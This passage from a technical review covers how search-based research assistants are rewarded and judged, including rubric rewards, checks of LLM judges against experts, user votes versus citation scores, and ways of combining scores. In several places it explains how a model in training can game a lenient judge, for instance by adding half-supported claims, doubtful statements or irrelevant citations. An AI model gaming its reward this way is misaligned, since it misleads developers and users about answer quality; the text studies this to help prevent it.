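Simply making answers shorter may not help. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a version whose answers were 42 per cent shorter but no more appropriate. The paper attributes the problem to adding up separate criteria, and describes length as "the vehicle, not the cause". This is compatible with the FORK results, because FORK penalises useless or false sentences and has no separate penalty for length. A model with a word limit could still fill the space with doubtful statements that might match something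 on the list.

DR Tulu seems to have avoided the worst of this, since its answer precision rose along with its coverage. Its criteria that penalize faults may have helped, but Shao and colleagues did not separately test how these criteria affected length.

### When related models write and mark the criteria

GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria for DR Tulu, and GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model from the same family, marked the answers. If both models make the same factual error, a wrong criterion can enter the list and the judge will reward answers that repeat it. The model in training may also learn to write whatever that one judge scores highly. In one comparison, skipping the fine-tuning stage and training directly from Qwen3-8B produced a higher training reward but much lower benchmark scores. Shao and colleagues suggest the training judge's preferences as one reason, along with differences between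 the training and benchmark rubrics.

DR Tulu was trained with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, but its gains carried over to judges from another family. GRPO raised its scores by 16.0 points on ScholarQA-CS2 and 6.4 points on DeepResearch Bench, both graded by Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's models graded the other two benchmarks, including ResearchQA, which GPT-4.1-mini itself graded.

Shao and colleagues also ran 1,000 training steps with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, as both the writer and the judge. The average benchmark score rose from 53.9 before GRPO to 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT models. Training therefore appears to help even when the writer and judge come from the same family. Shao and colleagues did not test a writer and a judge from different families, so how much using related models hurts training is unknown.

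Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a training judge gave undeserved credit by having three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, check criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

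The most common error, about a third of the total, was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion. A judge might mark "says when the bridge closed and when it reopened" as met when the answer gives only the first date. DR Tulu's instructions for writing the initial criteria call for several precise requirements in each one, which allows this error. Splitting up these criteria would make the marking easier but the list longer.

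GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric marking in general rather than from one model's weaknesses. But both judges are OpenAI models, so a judge from another family might make different mistakes.

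## Checking the automatic judge against experts

A completeness score measures completeness only if the automatic judge marks each nugget or criterion roughly as an expert would. The same applies to judges of citations, relevance and overall quality. Testing an automatic score against human judgement is called meta-evaluation, and its results depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

### The procedure

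1. Sample answers of the kind that the judge will have to mark.
2. Have at least two experts label the same units as the judge (claims, criteria, paragraphs or whole answers), with the same instructions and without seeing the judge's marks.
3. Compute how often the experts agree with one another.
4. Compute how often the judge agrees with the experts on single answers.
5. Average the marks for each system, and compare the judge's ranking of the systems with the experts' ranking.

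Expert labels take a long time to produce. For *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial research reports, eight specialists used the same guidance as the judge, and a single report could take an annotator tens of hours. Asking people whether the judge's mark is reasonable is much quicker. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators did this for 254 criteria and approved 97.5 per cent of the marks. But someone who would have given a report 6 may well accept a 7 that comes with a plausible explanation, so this approval rate is weak evidence of how often independent markers would agree with the judge.

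The test also needs answers that nobody used to build the judge. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had three experts score 120 reports, adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores came close to the experts', and then measured the remaining gap on the same reports. The gap averaged 0.72 points for quality on a scale of 0 to 4, and would probably be larger on new reports.

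A percentage means little without knowing what a trivial judge would score. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for expert-level reports, had two people check 100 cited claims. The final labels included 82 supported claims and only five unsupported ones. A checker that accepted everything would have been right on 82 of those 87, or 94 per cent. The automatic checker that they adopted, which reads only the two most relevant chunks of each page, was right 77 per cent of the time. (It did better, at 88.5 per cent, on a second set with deliberately falsified claims.) Cohen's kappa corrects for this problem:

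$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two human checkers had a kappa of 0.80, which is high.

The rate at which experts agree with one another is a useful comparison for an automatic judge, but a judge can exceed it. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58 per cent of the time, while the LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time. The higher figure doesn't make the judge better than an expert. If 70 per cent of experts prefer the same report in every pair, two randomly chosen experts agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random expert 70 per cent of the time. A judge that agrees with experts only as often as they agree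 with one another may therefore still be making many avoidable mistakes.

Ties also affect how often people agree. When pairs of people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time but preferred opposite ideas in only 10 per cent of cases. In the other 46 per cent, one person saw a tie and the other did not.

### Right about systems, wrong about answers

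Suppose an expert and a judge mark two systems' answers to four questions, out of ten.

| Question | Expert: A | Expert: B | Judge: A | Judge: B | Does the judge prefer the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | No |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | No |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | No |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | Yes |

The judge scores the wrong answer higher on three of the four questions, but its averages are exactly right because its errors cancel. Averaging over $n$ questions shrinks the typical random error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a typical error of two points per answer becomes 0.2 points over 100 questions, which is accurate enough for a leaderboard. Averaging doesn't remove the error when the judge consistently gives system A extra points for something like its formatting.

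GRPO compares answers to the same question, which are the entries in one row of this table. If A and B are two rollouts for question 1, the judge's marks of 6 and 7 give them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and training makes B, the worse answer, more likely. Random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of questions, so they mainly slow training down, but mistakes with a common cause push the model in the same direction each time. Answer-level agreement is therefore the figure to check before training, and if it is low, the next step is to find out which kind of mistake is responsible. AutoNuggetizer's agreement with human assessors was also much higher for systems than for answers to a single question.

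### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran an unusually thorough check on their own benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2. It has real questions about computer science, 100 for development and 100 for testing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores coverage, relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), citation precision and citation recall. The overall score is the average of these four.

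Five experts, four of them with doctorates, compared reports from six systems. For each question, an expert read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes per question. The 200 questions gave 600 pairs of reports, and two experts compared each pair. The automatic judge's scores are decimals that almost never tie, so Hwang and colleagues counted small differences as ties, choosing the cutoff that gave the judge about as many ties as the experts.

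The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0 per cent of pairs. According to the paper, agreement rises to 82.9 per cent if pairs where one expert chose a tie and another chose a winner earn half credit. But half credit on all the remaining pairs would raise agreement only to 77.5 per cent, so the 82.9 per cent figure was probably calculated with full credit. If so, the experts preferred opposite reports in about 17 per cent of pairs.

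| System | Experts' ranking | Judge's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA, small fine-tuned version | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI deep research | 3 | 5 |
| Storm | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Kendall's τ between the judge's and the experts' rankings of the six systems was 0.40. The rankings disagree on four of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of those pairs involve Elicit. Without Elicit, τ was 0.70. A possible reason for the disagreement over Elicit is that the researchers had put all reports into a common format, which may have spoiled its intended presentation. But they singled out Elicit after seeing the results, so the 0.70 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 0.40 is also weak evidence, because a random ordering of six systems would match the experts at least as well as the judge's ranking does about one time in seven.

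For single answers, τ was only 0.25. If there were no ties, the judge would have put about 62 per cent of pairs in the right order. On pairs where both experts agreed, τ rose only to 0.36. The judge's verdict (one report, the other or a tie) matched an expert's 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with roughly a third for guessing.

Agreement with the experts changed little when Hwang and colleagues rescored the reports with several models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, staying between 51.5 and 57.1 per cent. The judges' overall scores correlated strongly with one another (0.73 to 0.92), so agreement between two LLM judges is weak evidence that their scores are right.

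### Does each metric measure what its name says?

An expert may prefer a report for its clarity, which none of the four metrics covers, so a medal can't show whether the relevance mark measures relevance. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran two smaller studies in which experts also marked each metric separately. The experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked the citations of five to eight central claims per report.

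In one study, four experts chose questions in or near their own field (20 questions, 60 pairs). In the other, all five experts wrote their own questions on topics they knew very well (25 questions, 75 pairs). The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the expert.

| Judge's mark | Near field: expert's preference | Near field: expert's mark on the same metric | Own questions: expert's preference | Own questions: expert's mark on the same metric |
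|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 54.7 |
| Coverage | 25.0 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Average of the four | 65.0 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

The automatic coverage score agrees with the experts' own coverage marks about 60 per cent of the time, but with preferences only 25 per cent of the time. Someone who had checked it only against preferences might have discarded a fairly good metric. For citation precision, agreement was near 50 per cent in both comparisons.

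The experts' and the judge's citation scores differed partly because they had checked different claims. In the Calder Bridge answer, an expert who checked claims 1 and 2 and a judge that checked claims 3 and 5 would report very different citation recall even if they agreed about every claim. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked. Agreement rose to 69 per cent on whether a claim had full support and 75 per cent on whether a citation supported its claim.

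In 85 per cent of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Across all the claims that both checked, the judge's citation recall would be about 22 points higher than the researchers'. If every report gained the same 22 points, the gain would not affect GRPO training. But if the judge is lenient mainly towards partly supported claims, a model can raise its reward by writing more of them.

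### How much expertise the markers need

Agreement between experts and the LLM judge on the overall score fell from 65.0 to 57.3 per cent when the experts marked answers to their own questions, where their expertise was deeper. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge resembles a researcher from a neighbouring field more than a specialist.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 60 and 75 pairs, a gap of eight points could easily be chance. The two studies also used different questions, a slightly different group of experts, and another system, Falcon, in place of Elicit. The statistics are sometimes inconsistent too. On relevance, agreement rose with expertise from 43.3 to 54.7 per cent, while τ fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23.

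A second follow-up gives better evidence that expertise has an effect. Experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, and saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. Those who had written the question and those from a neighbouring field both kept their own mark only 15 to 17 per cent of the time. The experts from a neighbouring field more often switched to the judge's answer, while the question writers more often called the difference a matter of opinion. The low rate at which both groups kept their marks also shows how much it matters that experts label passages before seeing the judge's reasoning.

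The experts also valued different things. One expert's preferences followed their own marks for relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on citation recall. A single weighting of the four metrics can't match both experts' preferences, however accurate the judge is.

### Why other studies report closer agreement

Han and colleagues tested DEER on 45 reports, three for each of 15 tasks. Two specialists in the subject gave each report an overall mark from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average of the two with the marks of five LLM judges. The judges ordered 84 per cent of pairs of reports the same way as the specialists, while the two specialists agreed with each other on 79 per cent. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, was 0.73 between the judges and the specialists and 0.81 between the two specialists.

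*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a score for how broadly and deeply a report covers a subject. Three experts rated 72 reports, six for each of 12 questions. Among reports on the same question, τ between the automatic scores and the experts' average ratings was between 0.70 and 0.75, which means that about 85 to 88 per cent of pairs of reports were in the same order in both.

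Both results concern answers to the same question, so they are relevant to training. Both are also far above the 0.25 for ScholarQA-CS2, and several design differences could explain the gap.

The choice of systems matters a great deal. Hwang and colleagues recomputed their own figures for different subsets:

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts (%) | Agreement between judge and experts (%) |
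|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1 | 83.7 |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1 | 71.4 |
| All six | 55.0 | 51.6 |
| Two best | 55.3 | 43.4 |

The same judge's agreement with experts ranges from 43 per cent to the 84 per cent found in DEER, depending only on which reports it compares. The DEER reports came from five quite different systems, including commercial agents and an open one. Rollouts from one model in training are probably more like the reports of the two best ScholarQA systems, one of which was a fine-tuned relative of the other.

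DEER and DRBench Pro also compared the judge with an average of two or three experts, which removes some of each expert's personal taste, whereas the ScholarQA-CS2 figures use individual verdicts. Because an average is easier to agree with than one person, DEER's 84 per cent agreement between judge and experts is hard to compare with its 79 per cent between specialists. Finer scales and averaging also produce fewer ties than medals.

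Some of the improvement is probably real, because both benchmarks make the judge's task easier. For each DEER task, a specialist listed what a good report must contain. Judges given only five broad dimensions ordered 77 per cent of pairs correctly, and judges given DEER's 101 general criteria did no better, at 76 per cent. Adding the specialist's list to the general criteria raised this to 84 per cent, and the five judges also agreed with each other more.

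DRBench Pro breaks the judging down further, into about 306 narrow criteria per report. Each criterion is whether the report covers one specific relationship. Huang, Yan and colleagues compared 3,695 of the judge's decisions on these criteria with human-reviewed labels. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that the more common label doesn't dominate. The judge scored 0.893 with two labels, "covered" and "not covered", and 0.806 when "partly covered" was added. *AuthTrace* (2026), a test of questions about one author's writings, found that partial credit caused most of the disagreement between judge and annotator. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and with 306 of them many random errors cancel within a single report, much as they do when a system's score is averaged over many questions.

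How the criteria are combined also affects agreement with the experts. Using the same judge decisions, the share of criteria met had a rank correlation of 0.597 with the experts' overall ratings, compared with 0.833 for the full formula, which accounts for how the facts are connected.

DEER's specialists gave each report only one overall score, so their close agreement with the judge doesn't show that its separate scores for analysis or structure measure those qualities. ScholarQA-CS2 got weaker results on a more demanding test.

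### What to ask for before training

None of these three studies trained a model on the score it had checked, so they can't establish how much agreement is enough. A reasonable minimum is for the judge to pick the better answer in at least 75 per cent of the pairs where experts agree which one is better. At 75 per cent, three updates go in the right direction for each one that goes in the wrong direction. Each pair should be two rollouts from the model about to be trained, answering the same question, because testing on reports from very different systems will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

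The judge's agreement with experts needs to be measured separately for each metric in the reward, using expert marks for that metric. Its errors also need to be checked for patterns, because a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time but nearly always errs in favour of longer answers or half-supported claims is a worse reward than one that is right 75 per cent of the time and errs at random.

About 400 pairs would be enough to estimate the agreement to within five percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if many pairs share a report. At the speed and pay of the ScholarQA-CS2 experts, two verdicts on each pair would take about 210 hours and cost about $6,500, which is modest for a project on the scale of DR Tulu. A second check midway through training, on the answers the model is writing by then, is worth part of the budget. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the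 weaker judge became less reliable as training went on, which a check made only at the start would have missed.

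## Why users' ratings and the automatic scores disagree

A judge could mark citations exactly as an expert would and still reward answers that users like less. Researchers have studied what users like by asking people to rate single answers, choose between two, or say how much they trust what they read. The results often conflict with the citation scores, and sometimes with one another.

### The 2023 audit

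Liu and colleagues had 34 crowd workers assess the answers of four commercial products to 1,450 queries. The workers rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that an answer was helpful and informative before they checked its citations. These ratings averaged 4.50, although on average the cited pages fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported their sentence.

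| Product | Usefulness (1–5) | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) | Word overlap with sources (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5 | 58.7 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7 | 68.7 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6 | 11.1 | 28.6 |

The correlation between citation precision and usefulness was −0.96, which can be reproduced from the four pairs of averages in the table. With only four points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost −1 to just above zero, so the result is not decisive. The correlation also compares products, so it doesn't show whether the better-cited answers of any one product seemed less useful.

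Liu and colleagues think copying causes the disagreement. Text copied from a page is nearly always supported by that page, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased pages about biological evolution, so its citations were correct but its answer didn't address the question.

This fits Bing Chat better than YouChat. When YouChat's citations supported a sentence, its wording was closer to the source than Perplexity's, yet YouChat had lower precision and a higher usefulness rating. Its citations fully supported only 11 per cent of its sentences, but workers still rated it the most useful system, so good citations can't have mattered much to them when they rated usefulness.

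### What Search Arena users voted for

The crowd workers rated answers to other people's questions, but users of Search Arena, which Miroyan and colleagues ran for seven weeks in spring 2025, asked their own. They read answers from two anonymous models side by side and could vote for one. The 24,069 conversations produced 12,652 votes on 13 models. To check that people weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the same pairs and agreed with the users 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

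To find out which features went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into ratings. With features added, it can be written as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k d_k)}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models and $d_k$ is the normalised difference between the two answers in feature $k$, such as length. The fit chooses the strengths and the coefficients $\beta_k$ that make the recorded votes most likely. If two models are equally strong and a feature has a coefficient of zero, the answer with more of it wins half the time. The last column of the table gives the chance of winning for an answer that is one unit ahead.

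| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning when one unit ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3 |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57.1 |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 56.8 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2 |

Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect either way.

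The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from only about 800 of the conversations, and Miroyan and colleagues stress that they are correlations. There are also at least two reasons to doubt that users were as indifferent as they seem.

A longer answer has room for more citations of every kind, and users liked longer answers. Miroyan and colleagues describe no control for length in this fit, so both coefficients may partly reflect users' preference for longer answers. The judge also had no label for partial support. Some of the citations it labeled "irrelevant" were loosely related pages, or pages from which the model had inferred slightly too much. A user might reasonably find such a page useful. For others, the model had made up the connection.

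### What researchers voted for

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found a different result among raters who know the literature. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a platform where 102 researchers chose between AI answers to scientific questions. Both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved documents.

They separated the number of citations from the variety of sources, which they measured by entropy:

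$$\text{diversity} = -\sum_{j} p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $j$, and the sum runs over every source that the answer cites. An answer that cites one page throughout scores 0. The Calder Bridge answer shows how the two measures can move apart.

| Version of the answer | Citations | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| As written (A and B twice each, C and D once) | 6 | 1.92 |
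| With one more citation of page A | 7 | 1.84 |
| With one citation of page E | 7 | 2.24 |

An increase of one standard deviation in diversity, relative to the other answer, raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 3.5). The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points (−5.3 to −1.8). The effect of diversity is only just distinguishable from zero, while that of citations is much more clearly so. Length made no significant difference.

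In a second dataset, with 169 comparisons by researchers with PhD-level training, the effects were larger but in the same direction. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and a higher number of citations lowered it by 6.5. These answers ended with a reference list, and having more citations that didn't match the list lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points. In this dataset, however, greater length raised it by 21.4 points. These effect sizes are rough because there were so few comparisons, all between the same two models.

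### Why the two sets of votes might conflict

The findings on the number of citations conflict partly because the two statistical analyses differ. For SciArena, Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of more citations with diversity held constant, as if the model cited every page twice as often. Few readers want that repetition. Miroyan and colleagues did not include diversity in their analysis of Search Arena, so an answer that cites six different pages counts the same as one that cites two pages three times each. A reader who likes variety and dislikes repetition could therefore produce a positive coefficient in Search Arena and a negative one in SciArena.

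On Search Arena, an answer with more citations often came from a model that had found more material, whereas on SciArena both models had the same documents. One Perplexity model on Search Arena won 63.9 per cent of its contests when set to use a large amount of search material and 57.6 per cent with a medium amount. The larger setting also produced more citations and longer answers, so users may have been voting for the extra information. For SciArena, Hou and colleagues also controlled for length and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other, which removes much of this effect.

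Expertise probably matters too, but the evidence is limited. Researchers who know a field may see a string of references as padding, particularly in the author-and-year style that SciArena uses, where four references can take up more room than the claim they follow. But researchers strongly preferred longer answers in only one of the two datasets, so expertise doesn't lead to consistent preferences. Hou and colleagues also did not check whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their results can't show that researchers would have rejected the irrelevant citations that Search Arena users accepted.

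The researchers could open the cited sources, but there is no record of how often they did. The Search Arena votes are evidence against subject being the main reason for the conflict. If it were, we would expect citations to help least on requests for analysis, which are closer to scientific questions than most Search Arena requests. But the number of citations mattered most on those requests, and it had no significant effect on requests for practical guidance.

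Fitting the same model as Hou and colleagues to the Search Arena votes would show how much of the disagreement between users' ratings and the automatic scores remains when diversity and length are held constant.

### Experiments on trust

An experiment that shows people the same text with different citations can isolate the effect of the citations, which votes can't do because answers with different citations also differ in other ways.

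Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers taken from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each was. Some participants saw no references, while others saw references that were sometimes valid and sometimes broken or invented.

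Invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones. The increase was larger for people without a college degree, which supports the idea that expertise partly explains the conflicting votes. When the topics were analyzed separately, only three of the nine showed a significant increase in trust.

Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw none, but the extra attention didn't lead them to trust the invalid references less. Among all participants who saw AI answers, those who reported more trust spent less time evaluating those answers.

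In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions. Participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations. In some groups the citations were the top Google results for the finished answer, and in others they were picked at random from those for other participants' questions. People rated their trust on a ten-point scale. They trusted answers with citations more, but five citations did not raise trust more than one did. The statistical test treats the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

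According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but the detailed results are less clear. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Among people who had checked the random citations, average trust was 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations. People who check citations are probably more suspicious to begin with, which would bias this comparison.

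Participants saw each citation only as a number unless they moved the mouse over it to reveal the address. They did this for under 10 per cent of the answers that had citations, so in more than 90 per cent of those answers a valid citation looked the same as a random one. But 42 per cent of the people who saw citations checked at least one, and someone who found an absurd address may have distrusted later answers. This could explain why random citations did worse here while the invalid references that Li and Aral used did not, since an address from an unrelated question is easier to recognise as wrong than a plausible invented reference.

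Neither experiment measured satisfaction. A person can trust an answer and find it useless, or value an answer while doubting parts of it.

### What LLM judges prefer

Developers often use an LLM judge instead of human voters because expert votes are expensive. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena pairs to three general open models and to Skywork, an open model trained specifically to judge answers. The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature added to an answer's chance of winning. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

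| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| Length | (−1.2) | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.4 | (0.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | 4.2 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 9.2 |

Most of the judges' preferences were stronger than the researchers'. Some of this is expected, since one model applies the same standard every time while 102 people don't. But the three general models preferred longer answers, a preference that didn't appear in the researchers' votes, and Skywork penalized extra citations more than three times as strongly as the researchers did.

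Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference lists in the smaller dataset without changing the answers' text. Inserting false publication years or scrambling the words in the titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that most titles led to the wrong page, made them only 2.0 to 4.0 points less likely to choose it, and the drop was not significant for two of the four judges. Swapped addresses are the more serious fault for a reader who clicks, but the judges could not open the links and had little to judge the list by except its appearance.

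### Usefulness and the look of evidence

People's ratings may capture usefulness that the citation scores miss. Bing Chat's answer about evolution is one example, and Search Arena has others. Citing Wikipedia lowered an answer's chance of winning there, and the rejected answers help explain why. One user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information over one that cited Wikipedia. Citation precision would have given both answers a perfect score if the cited pages supported them.

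The best evidence for this reading comes from a trial by Miroyan and colleagues, who entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general chat arena with and without search, and hid the citations of the version that searched. Over 544 votes the two versions did about equally well overall, but users significantly preferred the version with search on factual lookups, so they had noticed better content without seeing citations.

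People also reasonably think some claims need citations more than others, but citation recall counts every claim equally. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one should have a citation. They preferred medical sentences to those in every other category, choosing them between 57 and 76 per cent of the time. Most readers would prefer an answer that cites a source for a drug's side effects but not for its launch year to one that does the opposite, even though both have the same recall.

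The other explanation is that people reward answers for looking well supported. The strongest evidence for this is Li and Aral's experiment, which changed only the references and kept the text the same. The Search Arena coefficients also support this explanation, but more weakly, for the reasons already given.

Users' ratings and automatic scores probably disagree because they measure different things. Users can tell whether an answer addresses their question, is up to date and goes into enough detail. They can't tell whether a cited page supports a claim unless they open it, and most of them don't. Their votes are therefore good evidence of usefulness but poor evidence of whether the citations are correct. The votes are also a weak guide to accuracy. On 500 short factual questions, one of OpenAI's small search models was right 91.2 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6 per cent, but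 the OpenAI model won 29.3 per cent of its Search Arena contests and Gemini won 66.7 per cent.

### Training on votes

Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their data to train reward models, which learn to predict the answer that people will prefer. A model that learned the Search Arena coefficients exactly would reward a unit of irrelevant citations 96 per cent as much as a unit of supporting ones. Irrelevant citations are also easier to add, because the system can cite any page it has already retrieved, whereas for a supporting citation it has to find the right page.

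If the Calder Bridge answer cited all five pages after every claim, it would have five supporting citations instead of four and 20 irrelevant ones instead of two. Citation precision would fall from 4/6 to 5/25, but the reward would go up. Users voted on answers from models that had not been trained on those votes, so the votes include few examples of users rejecting anything this extreme. Users would presumably hate such an answer, but a reward model fitted to votes on ordinary answers might not predict that.

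One remedy is to include length and number of citations as terms when fitting scores to users' votes, then leave those terms out of the reward. When Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length, number of citations and type of source together, the models' scores moved closer to one another, especially among Perplexity's top three. But a longer answer with more sources may be better because it covers more, and the correction removes credit for that coverage as well as for padding.

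It would be cleaner to have voters compare answers with the citations hidden, as in the chat arena trial, and have a judge that reads the cited pages score the citations separately, so that voters aren't asked about things they can't see. Hou and colleagues instead propose giving voters explicit criteria for citations and a tool that shows the relevant passage of each source. This would keep everything in one vote, but each vote would take longer. They also recommend giving LLM judges access to the cited documents.

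Votes on a narrower question can be used more directly. Ando and Harada trained five models on about half of their sentence pairs with Direct Preference Optimisation, a method that makes the preferred option in each pair more likely without a separate reward model. Agreement with people's choices rose by roughly a tenth in three of the models, including the smallest, which had started at chance, but did not improve in the other two. Before training, the best of the 11 models they tested had agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unknown how much higher agreement could go.

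Whichever votes a developer uses, they can run a quick test on the reward model before training starts. They take a few hundred answers with good citations, randomly swap the cited pages within each answer, and score both versions. If the scores barely change, the reward model has not learned to distinguish supporting pages from irrelevant ones, and the developer needs to add a separate reward for citations.

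## Combining the scores into one reward that is hard to game

GRPO needs one number for each rollout, so a developer who wants to reward accuracy, citations and completeness has to combine their scores. The simplest way is a weighted sum. A gate gives credit for the other scores only if the answer is correct, while a hard minimum gives credit only if every score reaches a set level.

The table scores four answers with each of the three methods. The sum weights correctness at 0.7 and citation F1 at 0.3. The gate uses the same weights but gives wrong answers a reward of zero. The minimum requires a correct answer and a citation F1 of at least 0.5.

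| Answer | Citation F1 | Weighted sum | Gate | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum separates all four answers, which gives GRPO the most to learn from. But a gain on one score can offset a loss on another, so the total can rise while accuracy falls.

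Setting a hard minimum for each score prevents a model from offsetting a low score with a high one, but a weak model seldom meets every minimum. If a model meets each of four independent minimums half the time, only one rollout in 16 meets all four, and about 60 per cent of groups of eight contain no rollout that does. Every rollout in those groups scores zero, so they provide no training signal. Minimums therefore suit requirements that the model can already meet most of the time, such as correct formatting. A harmonic mean, as in F1, is a softer version. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.18.

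The weights in a sum can also mislead, because a score's influence depends on how much it varies within a group. In their work on declining to answer, Zhang, Fan and colleagues normalised each score within the group before adding:

$$A = 2\,z(\text{outcome}) + 3\,z(\text{coverage}) - z(\text{redundancy}),$$

where $z$ is the normalisation that GRPO applies to rewards. Coverage is a judge's mark for whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, and redundancy is a penalty for surplus citations.

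This stops a score with a wide range from dominating the others, but it also magnifies trivial differences. Suppose only one of four rollouts is right, and coverage is 0.4 for every rollout except one wrong answer, which has 0.5. If redundancy is equal, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and the wrong answer with slightly better coverage gets 3.5. Adding the raw scores with the same weights would have given the right answer a total of 3.2 and that wrong answer 1.5.

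### CaRR: checking the evidence behind an answer

The gate in *Chaining the Evidence* uses a score called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), which Zhang and colleagues designed to distinguish a fully checked answer from a shortcut. It works on puzzle-like questions with several linked clues, such as this invented example: "An engineer born in Aldport designed a bridge that closed in March 2021. Which company repaired it?"

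Before training, a language model splits the question into single facts, with a placeholder for each thing the search agent has to identify. The placeholder E0 stands for the answer.

1. E1 is an engineer born in Aldport.
2. E1 designed E2.
3. E2 is a bridge that closed in March 2021.
4. E0 repaired E2.

These facts stay the same throughout training. The scorer then checks each response in three steps.

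- Naming: the judge looks for the name that the response gives to each placeholder. A fact goes on to the next step only if the response names everything in it.
- Support: the software collects the text of the cited pages, and the judge decides whether it fully supports each remaining fact. Only text that the model saw counts, which means search snippets, the opened part of a page and keyword matches.
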